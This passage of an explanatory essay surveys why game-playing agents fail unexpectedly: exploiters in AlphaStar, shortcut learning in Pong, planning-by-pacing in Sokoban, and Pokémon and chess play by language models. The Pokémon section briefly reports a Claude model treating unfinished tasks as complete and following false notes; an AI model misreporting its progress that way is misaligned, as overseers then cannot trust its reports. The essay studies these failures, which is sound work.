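Some evidence suggests that the league closed many gaps. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents got better at beating a separate set of agents that followed particular human strategies. But training against an exploiter only teaches a main agent to defend against weaknesses the exploiter has found. Vinyals and colleagues note that random experimentation is unlikely to uncover a new strategy in StarCraft II, because a player who is good with ground units will do worse at first after switching to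 aircraft. Exploiters face the same problem. Starting from human play helps them find familiar strategies but probably makes them less likely to find one that no human has tried.

The adversarial policy that beat KataGo worked much like a main exploiter, except that its target couldn't learn from its losses. An exploiter finds a way to win from the normal start, but changing the starting position can also reveal weaknesses. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this with a football-playing program called TiZero. His method divides the pitch into 160 areas and searches each for positions where another program would do much better than TiZero. It keeps the worst cases and modifies them to find worse ones, building a map of where TiZero plays badly. A designer could use this map to choose training positions.

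### OpenAI Five in public

OpenAI Five also acted directly from a trained network. In April 2019 it played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, against thousands of human opponents. Vinyals and colleagues report that it beat a professional team and 99.4 per cent of its online opponents, though with simplified rules and a restricted choice of characters.

A few teams nevertheless beat it repeatedly in the public games. If every team had had the same 0.6 per cent chance in each game, a team that played twice would have won both games only about once in 28,000 attempts. The teams that kept winning must have had a much better chance than the average opponent. They may have found a tactic that the program couldn't handle, as MaNa did, or they may have been much stronger players. We can't tell which from the overall win rate, because it would be about the same in either case.

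### Why a Pong agent follows the wrong paddle

The habit a program has learned is easier to identify in Pong, where two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores a point when the other misses. Researchers often use Pong and other games for the Atari 2600 console to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the points it scores.

In the standard version of Pong, the agent plays against a simple computer opponent whose paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent can therefore find the ball's height by looking at either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and both methods earn about the same score.

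A simplified formula shows why training doesn't favour the better method. Suppose the agent moves its own paddle to the height

w × opponent's paddle + (1 − w) × ball

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent learns. In training, the opponent's paddle and the ball are at the same height, so every value of w gives the same result. Now suppose the opponent's paddle stops 50 pixels from the height of the ball. An agent with a w of 0 still moves to the right place, but one with a w of 0.8 ends up 40 pixels away and may miss. A real network uses far more complicated calculations, but it has the same freedom to rely on either cue.

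This is an example of shortcut learning, in which an agent relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. The cue stops working under distribution shift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Quentin Delfosse and colleagues in which agents played worse when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle or changed how it moved.

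The shortcut is hard to see by inspecting the network. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's action, mark the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. The maps don't show what the agent uses each object for. To find that out, researchers have to vary these objects independently and watch how the agent responds.

### Making Atari games easier

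Delfosse and colleagues introduced a collection of modified Atari games for such tests in *HackAtari* (2024). The collection has since grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Because the games' source code is not public, the researchers change values in the console's memory while a game runs. In the Pong variation LazyEnemy, they keep resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is heading for the agent, so the paddle stands still.

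Most of the variations should make a game easier, or at least no harder, whereas in many other tests a lower score might only mean that the new task is more difficult.

| Game | Change |
|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent's paddle stands still while the ball approaches the agent |
| Freeway | The cars stop, so the chicken can cross the road safely |
| Kangaroo | The monkeys and the coconuts they throw no longer appear |
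| Frostbite | The ice blocks the player jumps on are lined up and don't move |
| Space Invaders | The shields shift one or three pixels to the right |

Blüml and colleagues tested six widely used kinds of agent that learn from screen images: DQN, C51, M-DQN, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA. They also tested several that first receive a description of the objects on the screen. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game and never on the variations. The researchers compared the agents' scores on 17 games and about 30 variations. Three separately trained copies of each agent played 30 rounds per game.

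For both the original game and the variation, they subtracted the score that an agent moving at random gets in that version, so that points anyone would get in the easier game didn't count as evidence of skill.

Every kind of agent scored significantly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA did best among those that learn from images, but in a comparison of one variation from each of 15 games, it lost more than half its score on 10 of them. The other image-based agents generally fared worse. IMPALA's average on the variations was still above that of expert humans, since an agent that starts far above human level can lose much of its skill and still have a superhuman average.

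### How people coped with the same changes

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play the same 15 games. (The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another.) Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes.

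The participants did much better on the variation in 11 games and somewhat better in two. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation sends police cars after the player but also awards more for each robbery. Their scores fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze, but still less than the agents' did. The researchers suggest that the participants were tired or had memorized safe routes.

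This makes it hard to blame the agents' failures on harder games, but the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers chose the 15 games because they expected humans to cope with the variations and most agents had done worse on them. The results are good evidence that such failures exist, but they don't show how often a random change to a game would cause one. Everyone also played the original first. Beginners improve quickly, so some of their gains on the variation may have come from the extra practice.

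A lower score also does not always mean that an agent used a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player scores points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents concentrate on the monkeys instead of reaching the baby. If the monkeys disappear, such an agent loses its main source of points. It may have learned exactly what the scoring rewarded, much as AlphaGo learned to win regardless of the margin. The Pong test is easier to interpret because both players still score in the same way, and an opponent whose paddle stands still is no harder to beat.

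### Remedies for shortcuts

One remedy is to give the agent a list of objects, with their positions, colours and sizes, instead of the screen's pixels. Agents of this type were insensitive to changes of colour, as Blüml and colleagues expected. The most successful, SCoBots, used decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to choose its actions. It lost about 20 per cent of its score overall, the smallest drop of any agent, and less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 selected games.

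But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in these agents' scores. Giving an agent a list of objects doesn't stop it from relying on the wrong one. In Pong, the list still includes the height of the opponent's paddle, which is as useful a cue in training as it was on the screen. Earlier tests found that agents that work with objects also relied on this cue.

IMPALA's better results suggest that network design matters more than the choice among similar learning algorithms. Blüml and colleagues suspect that the way IMPALA collects and corrects its training data also helped. They did not test these features separately, so the cause is uncertain.

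A more direct remedy would be to vary the opponent during training. If the opponent's paddle stood still in some of the training games, an agent that followed it would lose points, so training would favour watching the ball. AlphaStar's league applied the same idea to whole strategies. But the designer, or an exploiter, has to find each shortcut first. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents could also learn the particular variations in HackAtari without getting better at handling new ones. They still think that an agent trained only on the original games would probably have learned the right behaviour if it could solve enough variations.

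The most recent method in the comparison, i-DQN, was published in 2025 and had the same problem as the older ones. The study appeared in May 2025, so it doesn't show whether later agents do better. It also left out Dreamer, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. Planning might help Dreamer adapt if its model predicted the ball's path from the ball's own movement, but a model that had learned to predict it from the opponent's paddle would lead to plans with the same mistake.

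## Sokoban: an agent whose walks in circles give it time to plan

A program that doesn't use search can still gain time to plan if its network has a memory, because it can make harmless moves while its internal calculation continues. This seems to be why an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box.

### A puzzle that one push can ruin

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of floor and walls and has to push every box onto a target. The player can push one box at a time and can never pull. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so if the corner isn't a target, the puzzle becomes unsolvable.

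Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on puzzles with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. Their best design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board. Each layer of the network updates a square's numbers using the board and the numbers of nearby squares. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. It carries the numbers over to the next move, so when the agent walks in a circle and the board looks the same as before, the network continues its calculation instead of starting again.

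Guez and colleagues tested whether trained agents could use extra time by making them wait for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle. The DRC agents solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty puzzles. An agent with a simpler memory, which was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

### Replacing circles with waiting

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent on two billion steps of play. It solved 99.3 per cent of ordinary test puzzles and 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty ones. On the medium puzzles they recorded 13,702 cycles, in which the player returned to an earlier square without moving a box. Most cycles began in the first five steps.

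When the researchers then made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early cycles disappeared. The table compares the agent's results with and without the wait.

| Result with six steps of waiting | Share of puzzles |
|---|---|
| Solved only with the wait | 6.87% |
| Solved only without the wait | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher score after waiting | 18.98% |
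| Solved both times, with the same score | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower score after waiting | 5.26% |
| Solved neither time | 16.50% |

The net gain of 4.6 percentage points (the paper's text gives 4.7) raises the share of solved puzzles to about 81.3 per cent. A wait of six steps was about the best, and the gain shrank slightly with longer waits of up to 16.

In one puzzle, the agent normally walked back and forth several times before it pushed anything, but after the wait it went straight to the first box. In another, it normally pushed one box in a way that cut a second off from its target, but after the wait it pushed the boxes in a workable order.

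These results don't rule out that the agent simply tends to move around at the start of a puzzle, whatever its network is calculating. A second experiment therefore replaced cycles with waiting wherever they occurred. When the agent was about to walk in a four-step cycle, for example, the researchers made it wait four steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of cases, it then took the same path as after the real cycle for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a solution in the training puzzles. In those cases, walking in a circle had the same effect on its later play as standing still.

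Waiting did not fully replace the cycles. After a real cycle, the agent avoided another one for at least as many steps 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.4 per cent after a wait of the same length. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers counted cycles, because they merged overlapping ones. But some of the cycles probably had a cause other than the need for time to plan.

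### Agents with less memory or none

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a smaller DRC agent, with one layer that runs once per move. It too walked in cycles at the start of puzzles, and giving it extra time removed about 60 per cent of them. The researchers suggest that more of this agent's cycles were accidental. It may instead have needed a longer wait, since it does less calculation in each step.

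A ResNet agent, which has no memory, almost never walked in cycles. It starts its calculation afresh on every move, so it gains nothing by returning to the same position and risks repeating the cycle forever. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that the training was long enough to remove harmful cycles. This is weaker evidence than the waiting experiments, because a cycle does less harm to the DRC agent, which loses only a few steps.

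### What the network does during a circle

The waiting experiments show that time matters, but they don't show how the network uses it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. It did far better than a probe given only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

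Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of planned pushes, and Bush and colleagues could watch this map change. In one puzzle, the network first planned a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was impossible. The researchers could also steer the agent by changing the internal numbers that held the plan. During training, the agent began to form such plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra steps.

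Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on their own agent. While the agent waited, the map of planned pushes covered more squares and became more accurate. The map's accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 100, rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 points at similar times in puzzles where the agent wasn't walking in a cycle. This difference doesn't show that walking in circles speeds up planning, because the agent may do it when its plan is least complete and has more room for improvement.

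The researchers then tried to change the agent's moves by altering the same internal numbers. When they changed the planned direction of a push, the agent followed the new direction 43.7 per cent of the time on average. That average includes pushes that would obviously have made the puzzle unsolvable, which the agent tended not to make. Changing the planned direction of the player's own walk worked only 7.1 per cent of the time. The player's path seems to depend mostly on the plan for the boxes, so when that plan is unfinished, there may be little to determine where the player walks.

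Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds such a plan. Certain numbers at each square, which they call path channels, stand for directions. If the number for "right" is high at a square, the agent will push a box right when the box gets there. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and puts negative values at obstacles.

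The slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, add that competing directions suppress each other until one wins. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it. When the researchers removed them, the agent ignored the wall.

This helps explain why a few extra steps make a difference. The filters that extend a path cover only a square and its immediate neighbours, so the network probably needs several passes to plan a long route, and more to undo it if the route hits a wall. If the agent pushes a box before then, it may be following a route the network would have rejected a few steps later.

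A reader of the post *Pacing Outside the Box* asked whether the agent uses the extra time to plan or just to analyze the current board more thoroughly. The later work supports planning, at least in the sense that the network forms and revises a sequence of pushes. It is less clear whether the network also compares several complete plans and picks the best. This matters little for explaining the circles, because extra time helps the agent either way.

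### Why training could reward the habit

In the version of Sokoban that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for each box it takes off, and gains 10 for solving the puzzle. It therefore loses 0.6 points by walking in a circle of six steps. If it makes a bad push, it can miss out on the 10 points for solving the puzzle and keep losing points for each step until time runs out.

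The full cost of a circle is higher, because training also uses a discount factor of 0.97 per step. Suppose a puzzle takes 30 steps to solve. If we leave out the small rewards for individual boxes, the solution is worth

10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4.0

at the start, and the step penalties reduce this to about 2.0. With a six-step circle first, the total falls to about 1.1. A puzzle that the agent never solves is worth about −3.2 if it runs to the limit of 120 steps.

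If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, a six-step circle must raise that chance to about 60 per cent to make up for the extra steps. If the chance is already above about 83 per cent, the circle can't make up for them even if it makes success certain. Training should therefore favour circles only in difficult positions, and most of the training puzzles were easy.

The same calculation can explain why the agent sometimes acts too soon. *Pacing Outside the Box* points out that such haste may be reasonable given the step penalty, because solving fewer puzzles more quickly can earn a higher score. In the puzzles that the agent solved only after six steps of waiting, it had put the first box on its target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. That push looked like progress but was a blunder, which walking in a circle first might have prevented.

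Taufeeque and colleagues describe the circles as a strategy the agent learned to gain time. But the agent may wander because it has no finished plan yet, and the habit may have survived training because it did little harm. The researchers' probe for an internal signal that the agent was walking in a cycle scored only 31 out of 100, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. This gives little support to the idea that the network keeps track of when it is walking in circles, though it could benefit from the extra time without keeping track.

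### Detours that time does not explain

About a quarter of the early cycles still occurred despite the six-step wait. Some may be accidents, and others may come from puzzles that needed more time. Longer waits can also do harm. In one puzzle from another collection, the agent succeeded after waiting up to 16 steps but failed after waiting 32 or more.

One detour seems to have had a different cause, a tie between two paths. The researchers built a puzzle with a single box next to its target and two equally good ways for the player to reach the box. The agent took three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers on the first step to strengthen either path, the agent followed that path without turning back.

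In another puzzle, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, pushing one off to make room for the other. A person who could solve puzzles of this kind would soon see that the second box needed a different target, so this is a better example of brittle competence than walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues say that such cases are rare.

The main result also may not hold for other agents. It comes from two closely related networks that play one game, with a particular penalty for each step. Guez and colleagues' simpler recurrent agent also had memory, but waiting didn't help it.

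### Testing other odd moves

The Sokoban experiments suggest a way to investigate any move that looks pointless. The researcher proposes a cause, changes it without changing the position, and checks whether the agent still makes the move. Watching the agent isn't enough, because a walk that gives the network time to plan can look exactly like an aimless one.

If the move disappears, the proposed cause was probably right, but the move may still have been useless. The agent's results help to settle whether it was. In Sokoban, waiting removed most of the early circles and led the agent to solve more puzzles, so the time the circles provided was valuable. Strengthening one path also removed the U-turn, but the agent then reached the box sooner, and there is no sign that the detour had helped it. Blocking the circles without giving the agent extra time would be a further test. If the circles are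 useful, the agent should then solve fewer puzzles.

The change must also be small enough to leave the rest of the agent's play intact. When Taufeeque and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers too strongly, the agent began to move at random, which would have removed almost any habit. The replacement experiment addresses this by also measuring whether the agent's later moves stay the same.

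The right fix depends on the suspected cause. For Leela's shuffling, the fix would be a reward for winning quickly rather than more time to think. If a language model walks in circles because it has lost track of where it has been, giving it a reliable record of its route should stop the circling.

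## Pokémon: battle agents that waste turns and language models that go in circles

Pokémon is a series of video games in which the player explores a world, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in turn-based battles. Some researchers test programs only on the battles, while others test them on the whole game. Battle agents sometimes spend turns on moves that achieve nothing, and language models playing the whole game sometimes wander or repeat actions that have already failed.

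### How a battle works

Each player has up to six Pokémon, with one on the field at a time. A Pokémon faints when its hit points (HP) reach zero, and a player loses when the whole team has fainted. On each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to use one of the active Pokémon's four moves or switch to another Pokémon. Switching uses up the turn, so the incoming Pokémon takes any attack the opponent chose.

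Some moves deal damage, while status moves do things like restore HP, poison the opponent or raise a Pokémon's Attack. Every attack has a type, such as water or fire, and does double, normal, half or no damage depending on the target's type. Players usually learn an opponent's moves and items only when the opponent uses them, so they have to guess until then.

### A sound heal and a wasted one

A move that does no damage can still be the best one. An invented battle shows the difference, using the damage formula from *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025). Two level-100 Pokémon have 300 HP each at full health, an Attack of 200 and a Defence of 250. Both use an attack with a power of 80 and get a 50 per cent bonus because the attack matches their own type. The most damage it can do is

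((0.4 × 100 + 2) × 80 × (200 / 250) / 50 + 2) × 1.5 ≈ 84

A random factor can lower this to 71. Our Pokémon moves first and knows Recover, which restores 150 HP, half of its full HP. It has already poisoned the opponent, which loses 40 HP at the end of every turn. We ignore misses, critical hits and switches.

Using Recover was a sound stalling move. Suppose our Pokémon has 130 HP left and the opponent has 240. If ours attacks twice, it faints on the second turn, because two of the opponent's hits do at least 142 damage. If it uses Recover first, it has 280 HP, enough to survive three hits. It then wins, because two attacks and three turns of poison remove at least 262 HP from the opponent.

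Now suppose the opponent has only 60 HP left, so any attack makes it faint before it can act. If our Pokémon uses Recover instead, we miss a certain knockout, and an opponent that also uses Recover ends the turn with 170 HP. Against an opponent that can't heal, the same mistake might matter little, because the poison would make it faint within two turns.

### Panic switching in 2024

*PokéLLMon* (Hu, Huang and Liu, 2024) tested GPT-4 on Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator. In the first tests, GPT-4 won 26 per cent of its battles against a simple rule-based bot, which human players beat about 60 per cent of the time.

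In one battle, GPT-4 kept using a water attack on a Pokémon whose special ability cancels water damage. The opponent used the free turns to triple its Attack and won. A human would have seen the word "Immune" on the screen, but the text description GPT-4 received left it out. When Hu and colleagues added the results of recent moves to the description, the win rate rose to 36 per cent. Adding information about types, moves and abilities as well raised it to 58 per cent.

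They then had the model write out its reasoning before choosing an action, a method called chain of thought. The agent began to switch Pokémon more often, sometimes on several consecutive turns. In one battle it met a powerful Pokémon and switched three times in a row. The opponent used those turns to quadruple its Attack and quickly beat the whole team. Hu and colleagues call this "panic switching".

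They also tried two methods that choose among several answers. In self-consistency, the model produces three answers independently and the agent plays the most common one. In tree of thought, the model proposes three actions and picks the one it rates best. Each version played 100 battles against the bot.

| Method | Battles won | Actions that were switches | Switches made right after another switch |
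|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no written reasoning | 58% | 17.05% | 6.21% |
| Chain of thought | 54% | 26.15% | 10.77% |
| Self-consistency | 64% | 16.00% | 1.99% |
| Tree of thought | 60% | 19.70% | 5.88% |

Given the average length of the battles, the last column corresponds to about 55 repeated switches with chain of thought and 6 with self-consistency, which is good evidence that voting reduced repeated switching. The win rates are weaker evidence, because a ten-point gap over 100 battles could well be chance.

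Voting makes the model's occasional choices rarer. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being a switch, at least two of three answers will be switches only 10.4 per cent of the time. The chance of switching on two turns in a row then falls from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being a switch, voting raises the chance of switching to 97 per cent. This could explain why repeated switches became rare while the overall switching rate hardly changed.

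The model's "panic" has a simpler explanation than emotion. In its written reasoning, the model focused on the opponent's strength and its active Pokémon's weakness, then chose an action that followed from this text. The next Pokémon faced the same opponent, which had often grown stronger, so similar reasoning led to another switch.

Instructions can also encourage switching. The prompt in *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025) tells the model not to hesitate to switch when it is in a bad spot. In the battles described in *PokéAI* (2025), by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to switch once in the first round and then stay with its choice, and it often lost HP as a result.

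After these changes, GPT-4 played about as well as its human opponents online, winning 48.6 per cent of 105 ranked battles in January 2024. It could stall well, poisoning an opponent and healing itself while the poison did damage. But it won only 3 of the 16 battles in which its opponent stalled, compared with 48 of the other 89.

In the worked example, an attack that does at most 84 damage will never defeat a Pokémon that recovers 150 HP every turn, so the attacker first has to use turns to raise its Attack. With four times the Attack, the same move does at least 276 damage. The agent lost battles against such opponents partly because it preferred immediate damage to moves that would have helped later.

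### Stronger agents and their wasted turns

The evidence that stronger battle agents waste turns consists of individual examples and researchers' impressions. None of the examples clearly shows an agent repeating a harmless move when it could have finished the game, and nobody has published a count of wasted turns.

The closest case is *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained networks on 475,000 human battles, reconstructed from Pokémon Showdown's records, and on battles between their own agents. The agents play without searching ahead through possible moves. The best agent ranked in the top 10 per cent of active players in the four oldest versions of the game, with an estimated 64 to 80 per cent chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

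Grigsby and colleagues noticed that their agents tended to use healing moves in clearly lost positions. They link this to the reward for each turn:

reward = h + ½s + f + 100w

Here h is the net change in health in the agent's favour, s counts conditions such as poison, f counts fainted Pokémon, and w is the result of the battle. Restoring half a Pokémon's health earns 0.5, which can outweigh at most half a percentage point of win probability. In a lost position no move improves the chance of winning by much, so that 0.5 can decide which one the agent picks.

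The same reward would not favour the wasted heal in the worked example, where Recover would earn 0.5 and a finishing attack 1.2 (0.2 for the opponent's last 60 HP and 1 for the knockout). Healing in a lost position may not be a mistake, since luck plays a large part in Pokémon and a longer battle leaves more time for a lucky turn.

Other failures did cost the agents games. They sometimes made "nonsensical decisions" in long battles, particularly against rare teams or unusual strategies, which suggests distribution shift. They also lost by running out of moves. Each move has a limited number of uses, but the researchers left the number remaining out of the network's input because they had assumed the agents would not survive long enough for it to matter. These losses became the final agents' most noticeable flaw. An agent could in principle have counted the uses from memory, but few of its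 training opponents forced it to learn this.

When an agent picks a move that is no longer available, the software plays a random legal action, so some odd moves late in a battle may not be the network's choice. The language-model agent in *Porimon* (2026) has a similar fallback. If all the model's answers are invalid, the software uses the move with the highest base power, and it picks a replacement for a fainted Pokémon at random. A spectator couldn't tell these actions from the model's own.

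*PokéChamp* runs a short search in which a language model suggests moves for both sides and rates the resulting positions. In online games against people in September 2024, the agent lost about a third by running out of time and won 76 per cent of the rest, or about half overall. The estimate that it ranks in the top 10 to 30 per cent of players excludes the losses on time.

In one battle, PokéChamp kept using Focus Blast, a fighting-type attack, while its opponent switched between two Pokémon that resist such attacks. A beginner with a type chart would probably have tried something else, so this is a good candidate for brittle competence, although resisted attacks still do some damage and the turns were not entirely wasted. PokéChamp also switched too often against opponents who stalled. In live demonstrations, people who knew they were playing PokéChamp noticed its trouble with switching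 and exploited it, much as MaNa exploited AlphaStar's response to his raids.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in the second half of 2025 that attracted more than 100 teams. The two battle winners used trained networks or search rather than a language model's reasoning. PA-Agent built on Grigsby and colleagues' method, and Foul Play searches ten or more turns ahead in promising lines. The organisers' strongest agents are now competitive with top human players but not superhuman.

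The weaker language models often made further mistakes after a small error and lost games they could still have won. Some Qwen models spent their time repeating damage calculations, and even rechecked how effective water is against fire. Karten and colleagues found this by displaying the models' written reasoning next to the battle, but they give no figures for how often it happened. The results alone would have looked like ordinary weak play.

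The competition's time limits made language models look worse than they were. Some agents switched to simpler methods when time ran short, and others lost on time. The organisers later added a leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time, where longer answers were not associated with better play. The top-ranked model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced an average of 54 tokens a turn, while MiniMax M2.5 produced 6,218 and came tenth of 14. This is only a rough comparison, because the models differ in many other ways and companies may count hidden reasoning differently.

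### Language models in the full adventure

In the adventure, a player has to find routes, talk to characters, solve puzzles and win battles over many hours. A language model receives a picture of the screen and usually some text, and answers with button presses or a command. The software that connects the model to the game, called a harness, can also provide maps, notes and route-finding.

In 2025, a Claude model with written reasoning and a harness took 35,000 actions to complete a small section of the game. An earlier Claude model without either had failed to leave the starting location. Karten and colleagues say that once false information entered a Claude model's context, the text it works from, the model followed wrong paths for long periods.

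Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025 with significant technical support, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. Joel Zhang, an engineer unaffiliated with Google, built the harness. The first run took 813 hours and a second, after some adjustments, took 406.5 hours, according to NDTV.

Google called one problem in these runs "Agent Panic". According to its report, quoted by PC Gamer, Gemini's reasoning got visibly worse when its Pokémon were low on health or on remaining move uses. For example, it stopped using the tool that finds routes. This is a correlation that observers noticed, not an experimental result. Pokémon also tend to run low on health in long, dangerous areas, which are harder to navigate anyway. Someone could test whether low health itself matters by restarting the game from the same place with healthy and injured teams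 and comparing the model's decisions.

By early 2026, language models had finished several Pokémon games, including Red, Blue, Crystal and Emerald. GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps, Gemini 3 Pro finished Crystal, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, near the end of its game. Frontier models can therefore finish a Pokémon game without staying stuck, at least with a suitable harness. But these runs don't show which model plays best, because the games and harnesses differed and the projects defined a "step" differently.

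### What the harness supplies

Karten and colleagues compared several harnesses as they were in mid-2025. The table lists what each harness gave the model besides the screen image.

| System | Information about the game | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable squares, state of the team | Route-finder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, state of the team, money, colours of squares | Buttons, a map the model builds itself | List of goals, notepad |
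| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, which squares are passable | Route-finder, running code, tools the model makes | Notepad, map markers, a stored map |
| General coding agents | Map, team, bag | Route-finder, buttons | The text in the model's context |
| PokéAgent | Map, team, bag | Route-finder, memory, checks on progress | Knowledge base, record of actions |

A model may walk straight to a door because the route-finder planned the path, or into a wall because it ignored a tool that would have helped. Running the same model with different harnesses shows the effect of the harness itself. The PokéAgent Challenge made this comparison on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first major opponent. An average human finished this part in 1 hour and 22 minutes.

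Without a harness, frontier models made almost no progress because they wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. This isn't brittle competence, because the models were not playing well in the first place. With the PokéAgent harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. A competition entry using a language model and a more specialised harness finished in 1 hour 29 minutes, close to the human average.

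The game keeps running while the model thinks, so these times don't measure how much a model went in circles. The entry with the fewest actions, 649, came fifth by time. The fastest entry took 40 minutes and 1,608 actions. Its designer used a language model to write simple programs for each part of the route, then trained small, fast networks to imitate and improve on those programs.

### Why the models go in circles

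One proposed reason language models go in circles is that they have no reliable record of what they have tried. A model can reread only the text in its context, and a harness has to shorten or drop old text during a long game. In the Emerald test, general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI had a map and a route-finder but often lost track of their progress. The PokéAgent harness worked better with the same underlying models. It added a lasting store of notes, separate checks on progress, and a component that works out why the agent is stuck, so the comparison supports memory as a cause but doesn't show how much it matters by itself.

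The battle experiment with GPT-4 isolates this cause better. The model repeated a useless attack when its input left out the result, and began to change its action after failed moves once the researchers included the results. These results covered only the last few turns, however, whereas an adventure may require the model to remember a blocked path from hours earlier.

Misread screens are another likely cause. A model that mistakes a wall for a path may keep walking into it even if it remembers its earlier attempts, because the screen still seems to show a way through. Karten and colleagues quote an observer who said of Claude that "it barely knows what up and down are". They also cite a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in Pokémon Crystal, in which vision errors remained a leading cause of failure even though reasoning had improved. But poor vision can't explain every failure,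 since the coding agents got lost even with a map in text form.

False notes can make matters worse. If a model writes that it has already spoken to a character when it has not, it will look for the next event somewhere else, and each failure may lead it to revise its route instead of the note. Karten and colleagues saw this pattern in Claude. Their harness has a separate component to check whether a task is complete, because the main model sometimes treated unfinished tasks as complete. They did not report a test with and without this component, so its benefit is uncertain. They also found that access to Pokémon wikis sometimes made play worse, because the model found contradictory advice or applied instructions for another version of the game.

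The competition entry that used the fewest actions kept notes from only the last ten turns, so that old information could not build up. It also had a guidebook with instructions for each stage of the route. The guidebook reduced the need for a long memory, so it is hard to say whether discarding old notes helped.

A model may also repeat itself because a long list of similar actions in its context makes another one a likely continuation. The Qwen models' repeated calculations fit this explanation, as do GPT models that kept to a poor plan for hours or days. However, both habits could also come from a failure to judge that the calculation or plan was no longer useful. The effect of repeated text is the least tested of the four causes. A researcher could test it by replacing the list of failed attempts with one sentence saying that they had failed. If the model then stopped repeating the action,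 the cause would be the way the record was written rather than missing information.

A language model can write out its reasoning before it presses a button, so it has less need than the Sokoban agent to walk in circles to gain time to think. Making the model wait instead of circling would show whether the circles serve any purpose.

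## Language models at chess and in unfamiliar games

Chess avoids some of the difficulties language models have with Pokémon. A few hundred characters of text can record a whole game, so the model has no screen to misread and no blocked path to remember from hours earlier. It still has to work out where the pieces are, and many models have failed at that.

### Club-level play from a text predictor

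In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model that continues whatever text it receives, such as the record of a chess game. Slatton (2023) estimated its strength at about 1800 Elo. It beat Stockfish on a setting he rated at 1700, lost respectably to one he rated at 2000, and never made an illegal move. Carlini, who plays casually, reported that it could beat him.

The model made illegal moves in further testing. *Debunking the Chessboard*, a 2023 post by Mathieu Acher, estimates the model's rating at about 1750 and reports illegal moves in 16 per cent of its games. If the model makes 40 moves a game, that is about one illegal move in 230, so a tester who plays only a few games could easily see none.

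GPT-4 was more capable in most other respects but played much worse. Slatton hoped to get it to about 1000 Elo. He gave it descriptions of the board and had it write out its reasoning, but it still lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead. Carlini found that it couldn't finish a game without making a few illegal moves. Other chat models did worse still. *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve* lists results that the search company Kagi obtained in March 2024. GPT-4 Turbo answered 16.3 per cent of the puzzles with an illegal move, Claude 3 Opus 46.4 per cent, and the chat version of GPT-3.5 68.3 per cent.

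In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight matched a range of models against Stockfish on its lower settings. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), all of them played poorly except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played surprisingly well.

### Format, chat training or data

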